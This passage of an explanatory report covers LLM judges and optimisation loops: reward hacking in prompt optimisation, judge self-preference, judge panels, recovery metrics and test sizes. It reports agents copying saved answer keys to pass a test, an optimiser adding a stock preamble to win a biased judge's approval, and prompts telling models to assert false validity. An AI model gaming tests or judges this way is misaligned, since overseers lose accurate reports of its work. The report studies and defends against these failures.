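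In another case, agents with file system access found saved answer keys and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test. Without file access, the pass rate was 68%.

In other cases, the judge was at fault. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. In a compliance task, the judge favoured certain legal terms, and the optimiser exploited this by adding a stock preamble full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

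A stronger judge might have prevented the last two failures, but not the parser default, the false labels or the exposed answers. Before replacing a judge, a developer should therefore read some of the winning outputs and trace how each got its score.

At the start, the code judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 46.3% of 54 code directories. Four rounds of rubric changes, including stricter definitions and caps for known defects, left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. Asking the judge for reasons before the score, without changing the rubric, then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

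The gain is smaller than it looks. These percentages correspond to 23 and 28 of the 54 directories, and the original judge had matched 25, so the new order matched only three more than the original judge. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54, and a model adjusted to imitate them rated the rest.

The rest of the evidence has similar limits. Wahi is the only author, all the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the code is private. Rates of 23.1% and 80.0% can't both come from the same number of cases in a set that small, so the number of cases probably changed between the two measurements. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

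### Reading the exploit in the prompt

One advantage of prompt searches over training is that the exploit often appears in plain words. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimised prompts for a Qwen3 model on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the model had to link two words through common phrases and list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader read these criticisms along with the links, so a response could score higher by omitting the criticisms.

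Optimising prompts against the flawed rewards generally increased cheating and lowered the true reward. But the prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described it, for instance by telling the model to assert that every connection was valid. A monitor detected cheating more reliably from these prompts than from the written reasoning of models that had learned to cheat through training. The true reward rose again when another model removed those instructions.

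The main reward results come from runs that explicitly asked the optimiser to look for exploits, because the optimisers seemed to avoid suggesting them. The editing model was also told which exploit to remove, whereas a developer reading an unfamiliar prompt would first have to recognise the exploit. In rare cases, a prompt caused cheating without describing how to cheat.

### Does the method of search matter?

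Training changes a model's parameters, selection picks from several outputs, and prompt optimisation changes the instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how all three respond to the same scoring error, using an exact calculation with five possible outputs instead of real models.

A randomly drawn output has an average value of 0.31. The first flawed score is highest for the rarest output, which appears 0.5% of the time and has a value of 0.10. Picking the best-scoring of 10 outputs raises the average value to 0.67, but picking from 100 lowers it to 0.29, below a random draw, and picking from 1,000 lowers it to 0.10. Across these three sample sizes, the average score rises from 0.81 to 0.95 to almost 1.

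In the calculation's stand-in for training, the value also peaked and then declined, from 0.67 to 0.40. The stand-in for prompt optimisation could shift the probabilities only in a limited way, and its value ended at 0.60. But that limit gave no protection against a second flawed score, which overrates the most common output. Because that output is worth nothing, the value under prompt optimisation fell to 0.04. Even picking the higher-scoring of two outputs lowered the value to 0.18.

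None of the three methods is safest in general. A restricted search is less likely to reach a rare error but can still exploit a common one. Real prompts may behave quite differently from the mathematical stand-in, and the paper's main example of a prompt exploit, the stock preamble, comes from the same author's field report. The paper therefore offers a useful way to think about the problem but little new evidence.

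### Candidates written to persuade

Sellers and job applicants write their own descriptions, so they can also write them to win the judge's approval. Suppose one product is better than another by 1 point, and the judge's error on each has a standard deviation of 2. The better product wins 64% of the time. If the other seller adds 2 points with a more persuasive description, the better product wins only 36% of the time. If both sellers do it, the figure returns to 64%. The buyer then gains nothing from the persuasion, but a seller who stops while the other continues will win less often.

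Averaging repeated scores makes this worse, because it removes the random error but leaves the effect of the persuasion. With no random error, the worse product would always win. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how someone who knows the measure can make selection serve a different goal. A seller who knows what raises the judge's scores can put more of it into the products they most want to sell, without having to control the judge.

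A search can win a model's approval without lying, as Allouah and colleagues found when an AI rewrote product titles in their shopping experiments. The word-link task suggests another problem, that candour can lower a score. An applicant who mentions a weakness may lose to one who has the same weakness and doesn't mention it.

The most direct protection is to keep the persuasive text away from the judge. Biddulph and Carroll did this in part of their true-reward measure, where a model graded the word links with the commentary removed. A shopping program could reduce each page to price, weight, battery life and return policy, with a blank wherever a seller gives no figure. Sellers could still give false figures, so the program should use independent tests or the shop's own records where it can. This method also discards any information that doesn't fit the fields, and the ability to use that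 information may be the reason for choosing a language model.

### Does a judge favour its own work?

A judge may also prefer candidates it wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

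| Model | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Places by which it favoured its own answer | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
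| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The last column is misleading on its own, because Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above almost every rival, but the other models also ranked its answers highly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a high win rate can come from better answers as well as from bias. Comparing how different models ranked the same answer avoids mistaking one for the other.

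But it doesn't show which judge was right. The other seven may share their own preferences, and doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking about 1.3 places higher. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared.

Hiding the authors' names does little to help. On a subset of 200 questions, revealing them slightly reduced the preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which remains when the names are hidden.

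Self-preference matters most when candidates come from different sources, such as when a model judges its own timetable against one written by a person. If the judge wrote every candidate, self-preference may favour them all to a similar degree and change their ranking less. Using a judge from another model family has limits as a solution. Zhou found that, after training, Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the Qwen model's wrong answers.

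### How much do more judges help?

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for what remains. If *J* judges each have an error variance of *σ*² and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the averaged error is

*σ*² × (1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Applied to the earlier example, with 100 candidates and *σ* = 2, the formula gives these results.

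| Panel | Standard deviation of the averaged error | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| Five judges, correlation 0 | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.45 |

When judges' errors are half correlated, a panel of any size is less effective than five independent judges. In one of the paper's tests with real models, a panel of four was only as effective as about 1.5 independent judges.

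Disagreement within a panel can't reveal the part of the error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a candidate by 3 points, the differences between their scores don't change. The panel may look confident because its members agree, even though they share the same mistake. Detecting the shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a mathematical answer key or a measured result.

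Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on school maths, with 32 candidate answers per question from a very small model that was right 3% of the time. Selecting by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%. More complicated ways of combining the scores did not beat a plain average by more than chance could explain. This was one task with a weak generator, so stronger models could give a different result.

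Requiring unanimous approval from a panel of judges isn't a reliable defence against an intensive search either. In Zhou's maths experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted at least 55% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which was not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%. A panel is therefore more useful for choosing among a few existing candidates than as a training target.

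### Checks the judge can't overrule

A program can catch some errors without relying on the model's judgement. For example, it can reject every flight over 350 dollars before the model sees the list, so no airline can persuade the model to choose one.

Wahi's later system applies this idea to prompts. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply the edit. Before the review, fixed checks reject any edit that makes too many changes, tells the agent to open files or breaks the required output format. The reviewer can't reverse a rejection. If the edit passes, the program runs the new prompt on the test cases and restores the old one if the pass rate falls.

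About 50 rounds produced 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A person caught the placeholder rubric, which is included in the total, so the checks alone account for fewer than 13. Nobody counted the harmful edits that got through, or ran the same loops without the checks for comparison.

A fixed check works only for requirements that someone can write down. Some of the test runs also used a model to judge free-form answers, so a persuasive but wrong answer could pass both the review and the test.

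### Cases the optimiser never sees

Withholding some test cases from the optimiser can reveal when a prompt has memorised the others. After tuning on 15 code directories, Wahi's judge matched 80% of the reference ratings for those directories, but only 51.9% of the ratings for all 54 directories.

The best evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases comes from a set of 100. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The held-back gain amounts to only two cases, so the close agreement between the two figures is weak evidence. Many of the other held-back sets had only four to eight cases, which is too few to detect much besides a large failure.

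Testing on new cases also doesn't help if the same biased judge grades them. The stock preamble would probably have raised the score on unseen contracts too, because the judge would have rewarded the same phrases. Detecting this bias requires a different grading method, such as having a lawyer count the defects that the agent found.

Wahi also recommends adding a few cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a contract case whose answer key mistakenly marked a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. The agents that copied saved answers passed it, which revealed that they were cheating. Passing such a case should trigger an investigation but not count towards the main score, since otherwise the loop would reward cheating.

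### When to stop searching

A smaller search is less likely to find the judge's worst errors if they are rare. With the second judge in the first table, the winner is worth 2.27 after 100 candidates but nothing after 10,000.

There is a mathematical limit on how much harm selection can do, but it soon stops being useful. In the comparison of search methods, Wahi gives two bounds that can be combined. If the judge's errors span a range of *M* points, picking the best of *n* candidates can increase the average overstatement by at most

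*M* × √( (ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*) / 2 )

This is 0.31*M* for two candidates and 0.96*M*, almost the whole range, for 16. A cap on the length of prompt edits doesn't provide even this guarantee, because one short sentence can change a model's behaviour completely.

The judge's score keeps rising after quality has started to fall, so it can't show when to stop the search. A developer could have people grade the winners of searches with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, without telling them which is which. If the winners from 1,000 are no better than those from 100, the extra 900 candidates are only giving the judge more chances to be wrong.

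## How can the model's choices be checked against what people want?

A developer can check a model's choices by collecting cases that already have a trusted answer and measuring how much better the model's picks are than random ones. Comparing the model's scores with people's scores across a whole dataset is quicker, but the scores can agree closely on average even if the model is bad at picking from any one list. Checking that the model is consistent isn't enough either, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

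### How high agreement can hide bad choices

Suppose a traveller and a model each use a scale from 0 to 100 to score three direct flights on one route and three overnight connections on another.

| Flight | Traveller's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct 1 | 90 | 70 |
| Direct 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Direct 3 | 70 | 90 |
| Overnight 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Overnight 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Overnight 3 | 10 | 30 |

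The correlation between the model's scores and the traveller's is 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Yet the model reverses the traveller's ranking of the flights on both routes, so it would book their least favourite each time. The correlation is high because both score direct flights above overnight connections, but that doesn't help to choose between flights on the same route.

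The within-prompt correlation leaves out this shared difference. For each route, the program subtracts the traveller's average score from each of their scores, and does the same for the model. On both routes, the traveller's scores become 10, 0 and −10 and the model's become −10, 0 and 10, so the correlation is −1.

### How much does a model's choice gain?

A correlation doesn't show how much a bad choice costs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures this with the recovery rate:

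recovery = (model's choices − random choices) / (best choices − random choices)

Each term is the average ground-truth utility of the candidates chosen. A recovery of 100% means the model always picks the best candidate, 0% means it does no better than chance, and a negative figure means it does worse than chance.

The traveller in the six-flight example at the start of the report would pay 50 dollars to save an hour. Counting the traveller's time, the flights cost the equivalent of 488 dollars on average, and the best one, C, costs 415. Picking C therefore saves 73 dollars compared with the average random pick. Flight B costs 430 and saves 58 dollars, so a model that picks it recovers 58/73, or about 80%, of the possible gain. Picking E recovers 11%, and picking F gives −16% because F costs more than the average.

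Recovery rescales regret so that random choice scores 0% on average and the best choice scores 100%. Flight B's regret of 15 dollars is about 20% of the average regret of a random pick, so its recovery is about 80%. Over many requests, the program averages the utilities before dividing, so a request whose candidates differ widely in utility counts more than one whose candidates are about equally good.

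### GPT-5 as the judge

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers written by versions of Meta's Llama. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100. The program picked the highest-scoring answer for each prompt, breaking ties at random, and checked that choice against stored reference scores for all four answers.

The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

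GPT-5's scores and the reference scores agreed mostly on which prompts drew better or worse answers. Some prompts drew poor answers from every version of Llama, and both sets of scores reflected that. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

Correcting the judge's scale doesn't help much. When Landesberg adjusted the scores of five other judges to match the reference scale more closely, without reversing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average. Recovery hardly changed, because a program that picks the highest-scoring option uses only the order of the scores.

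Candidates that are easy to reject can make a judge look better than it is. When the test included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart. So recovery is also misleading if the test includes bad candidates that the loop would already have rejected.

In a small pilot, the judge chose among several answers from the same model for each of 24 prompts, which is closer to a loop where one model writes all the candidates. The overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%, so a high correlation didn't guarantee good choices. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be quite different.

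The results for the five other judges come from a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Whether GPT-5.2's result is impressive depends on what the reference scores measure. Landesberg took them from an earlier project without relabelling the answers, and acknowledges that they are only a proxy for true quality. If they reflect people's votes, GPT-5.2 is a much better judge than GPT-5. If another language model produced them, the 69.4% may partly measure how similarly the two models score answers. The 24-prompt pilot has this problem because GPT-5.2 supplied its reference scores.

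### Scoring singly or in pairs

GPT-5 could have used any number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. It gave the same score to both answers in about two-thirds of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. Either GPT-5 couldn't tell the answers apart, or its rounded scores hid differences it had detected.

To find out, Landesberg took 7,000 pairs of answers and compared GPT-5's separate scores with its response when asked directly which answer was better.

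| | Scored singly | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Direct comparison helped most where the separate scores had tied. In 3,662 of these ties, one answer had a higher reference score, and GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. So GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included one of the deliberately unhelpful answers.

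The advantage of pairwise comparison is less certain with four candidates. Landesberg combined the available pairwise results for 3,741 prompts, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the text each method used, pairwise comparison did worse than single scores, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

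Comparing every pair also takes much more compute as the list grows, so a developer should test both methods on lists as long as those in the real loop, using the same amount of compute for each.

### Where do the right answers come from?

Every recovery rate depends on some measure of ground-truth utility, and for many decisions nobody has a perfect one.

Measured outcomes are the check that depends least on anyone's opinion. In the gene experiments, a laboratory measurement determined whether a gene was a hit, regardless of the model's prediction. Those datasets also had measurements for genes the model didn't choose, which is unusual. Normally, a traveller who takes flight C learns how that flight went but not how flight B would have gone, so the program can't calculate regret from ordinary use unless it sometimes tries a candidate the model rejected.

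An outcome may also leave out part of what the person wants. An airline's records show whether flight C landed on time, but not whether the traveller was glad to have paid more for it. The traveller's ranking covers this, though people can rank only a few candidates carefully, as in the LISTEN experiments. Asking the traveller to choose between the model's pick and a few alternatives takes less time. Repeating some of those questions a week later would show how often the traveller's answers change, which limits how well any model can predict them.

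Expert labels are useful when the outcome is years away or no single user owns the decision, but the experts may have information that the model lacks. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone runs the experiment. Its main labels come from reviewers' assessments, which may have relied on something that isn't in the proposal. So experts also judged 327 of the proposals from the text alone, and their labels are a fairer test of a model that reads only the proposal.

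### When a model plays the user

With a simulated user, the experimenter knows the right answer because they wrote the utility function. Ceyhan used simulated users to compare ParetoChat with older interactive methods. In one, the user names a target for each objective. In another, NIMBUS, the user marks which objectives should improve and which may get worse.

A language model plays the user and follows a written guide to each method. It requests a solution, responds to the result and requests another. A value function hidden from the optimiser then scores the solutions, so a method that takes sentences can be compared fairly with one that takes numbers. ParetoChat needed to evaluate fewer solutions than the other methods, but the quality of its results was less consistent. More rounds of conversation improved its results.

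The hidden function can also show where the loss came from. Suppose the best possible solution is worth 100 points to the simulated user, the best one that any of the system's formulas can select is worth 92, and the conversation ends with one worth 80. The system loses 8 points because none of its formulas can select the best solution, as when no weighted sum could select flight E. It loses the other 12 in the conversation, and translating the user's requests better might recover them.

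Ceyhan also describes a school-scheduling study in which Drossman and colleagues (2026) used language models with internal utility functions as the decision-makers. They compared general-purpose optimisation agents with more structured ones over several turns of conversation. Their results showed that it is important to assess the whole conversation instead of a single response. An agent may misunderstand the first request but still do well by correcting itself after an objection, or it may start well and then lose track of an earlier requirement.

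The final score in such a test comes from a fixed formula rather than a model's opinion, so it isn't circular, but the conversation can be. In the VORTEX simulation, the model responded to a request to "slightly prefer" low-income mothers by giving them three times as many calls. If the model playing the user also took "slightly" to mean three times as many, the test would show perfect understanding, even if a real health worker would have meant far fewer calls.

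The results also depend on the experimenter's choice of utility function. If the function is a weighted sum, a system that writes weights has an advantage it might not have with real users. The simulated user's preferences are also set from the start, while a real traveller may discover theirs only after seeing some flights.

Using a different model family to play the user would reduce the overlap in how the two sides use words, but both models would still have been trained on much of the same text. A stronger test would give the hidden utility function to people instead. Experimental economists often pay participants according to a table of points, which gives them a reason to pursue preferences the experimenter has chosen. Participants in this test could write the requests in their own words, and the program could still calculate the best solution.

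A trial on real problems can reveal other errors. When Ceyhan used ParetoChat to explore past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, the tool sometimes mistranslated preferences. Ceyhan therefore recommends letting users see and correct the parameters the model has chosen.

### Judging research proposals

Some decisions can't be checked by waiting for a quick outcome or asking a single user. A laboratory that funds one of several research proposals may not know for years whether it chose well, and it never finds out what the others would have produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer.

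Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals, first alone, then revising their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, the rate was 68% for preferences that a researcher was strongly confident about. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. Another 23% arose because the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so neither was necessarily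 wrong.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues got this figure by drawing each proposal's score at random from researchers outside the original discussion, so the two scores in a pair could come from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same person had scored both proposals, but this comparison was possible for only 50 pairs.

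The benchmark therefore covers proposals that at least one expert found easy to tell apart. The labels still contain errors. If all the researchers were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, two who agreed 77% of the time would each be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. This calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, which is doubtful when researchers value different things.

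Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching 60% of the labels, while most of the others were close to 50%. Part of its lead could be luck. Guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately to two decimal places, which is some evidence of real skill. The small gap between 60% and 58% also suggests that separate scores can work almost as well as direct comparison when the scale is fine enough.

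Fable 5 was much better at comparing proposals that answered different questions than proposals that answered the same one. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it matched only about 4 of the other 18. This is a serious weakness for an optimisation loop, which usually compares candidates for the same request.

This is probably because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although their instructions advised against it. This factor seemed to determine the choice in 42% of the explanations for same-question pairs and 5% of those for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. A single accuracy figure for all 92 pairs would have hidden both the weakness and this simple way to reduce it.

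A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Working alone, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A funder who spends a day on each proposal, or a model that can search the literature, might reach different conclusions.

Models did better in another test of research judgement. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas from 12 fields on qualities such as novelty and importance. On average, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between one expert and another. The smaller Qwen3.8 27B reached 0.43. The experts agreed least on whether an idea was sound, both with each other and with the models.

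GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in Baig and colleagues' experiment, so it may be a better judge. The tasks also differ, because the 72 ideas came from six systems of varying quality, while one system wrote all the AI safety proposals and had already filtered out the weaker ones. The correlation in *InsightPro* may partly reflect agreement about which fields or systems had the stronger ideas. A laboratory choosing among similar proposals in one field would need to know the correlation within that field.

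### How many cases does a test need?

With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If a model's true accuracy were 60%, a test of that size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

A standard formula gives the number of independent cases needed to detect a true accuracy of *p* when guessing would give 50%:

*n* = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5) )²

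The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an accuracy of 60%, this is

((0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the chance of detection to 90%.

| True accuracy | Cases for an 80% chance of detection | Cases for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

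The number of cases needed to show that a judge does better than chance increases about fourfold each time the gap between its accuracy and 50% halves. A developer who can collect only 50 cases can detect a good judge but not a slightly useful one.

The formula compares the model with chance. Comparing it with another method usually takes more cases, because the other method's accuracy is uncertain too. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the other method, a simple formula, is right 50% of the time. If exactly one of them is right in 30% of cases, the test needs about 233 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If their errors are unrelated, it needs about 390. Both figures assume that the two methods choose from the same lists, which is much more efficient than testing them on different lists.

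Cases that share candidates provide less information than cases that don't. The 92 pairs of proposals contain only 50 different proposals, and some appear in ten pairs, so a model that misreads one of these could get ten answers wrong for the same reason. If cases come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases, or about 370 instead of 194.

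### Running the test

Suppose a travel company wants to let a model book flights. It collects 500 past requests, along with the flights on offer, and asks each traveller to compare several of the best ones and put a dollar value on the differences. Before anyone writes a prompt, a program sets aside 300 requests at random. The developers use the other 200 to choose the prompt's wording, the model and how the list is presented to it. They then fix all three, including the exact model version, and run the test on the 300 requests set aside.

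The test should use the kind of flight list the model will receive in practice. If a filter normally removes every flight over the traveller's budget, the test should apply it too. Otherwise, avoiding flights the model would never be offered could raise its score.

The company should run simpler methods on the same requests. Random choice sets the zero point for recovery. A formula such as price plus 20 dollars an hour shows whether the model improves on a method that needs almost no computation. If it doesn't, the company should use the formula. Running the model without the preference statement shows whether it is responding to this traveller or to travellers in general.

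If the model also learns from past bookings, the company should check that it uses their results by running it again with the results shuffled among the bookings, as in the gene experiment.

The company can then report the average regret in dollars and the recovery rate, with a range for each. One way to get the range is a bootstrap. The program draws 300 requests at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average regret. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results give the range. Landesberg drew whole prompts with all their answers in this way, because the answers to one prompt aren't independent. To compare the model with the formula, the program should calculate the difference in regret for each request and bootstrap those differences, because two separate ranges can overlap even when one method is reliably better.

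The average can also hide a few very expensive mistakes. An average regret of 15 dollars could mean that every traveller loses 15 dollars, or that one in a hundred loses 1,500 and the rest lose nothing. The company should therefore also report the largest losses and have someone read those cases.

Some requests will still need a person. Landesberg found that a small gap between the model's top two scores was a weak guide to where a better judge would help. Disagreement between repeated answers worked better, but it captured only 26% of the benefit of sending that judge exactly the right cases. So the company should also check some bookings at random, including ones where the model gave the same answer every time.

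The company needs to test the system again when the model is updated, even if the prompt hasn't changed. It can reuse the 300 requests to compare the old and new versions. But if the developers rewrite the prompt to fix failures on those requests, the same requests no longer show how well the system will handle new ones, so the company needs to set aside fresh requests before testing the revised prompt.
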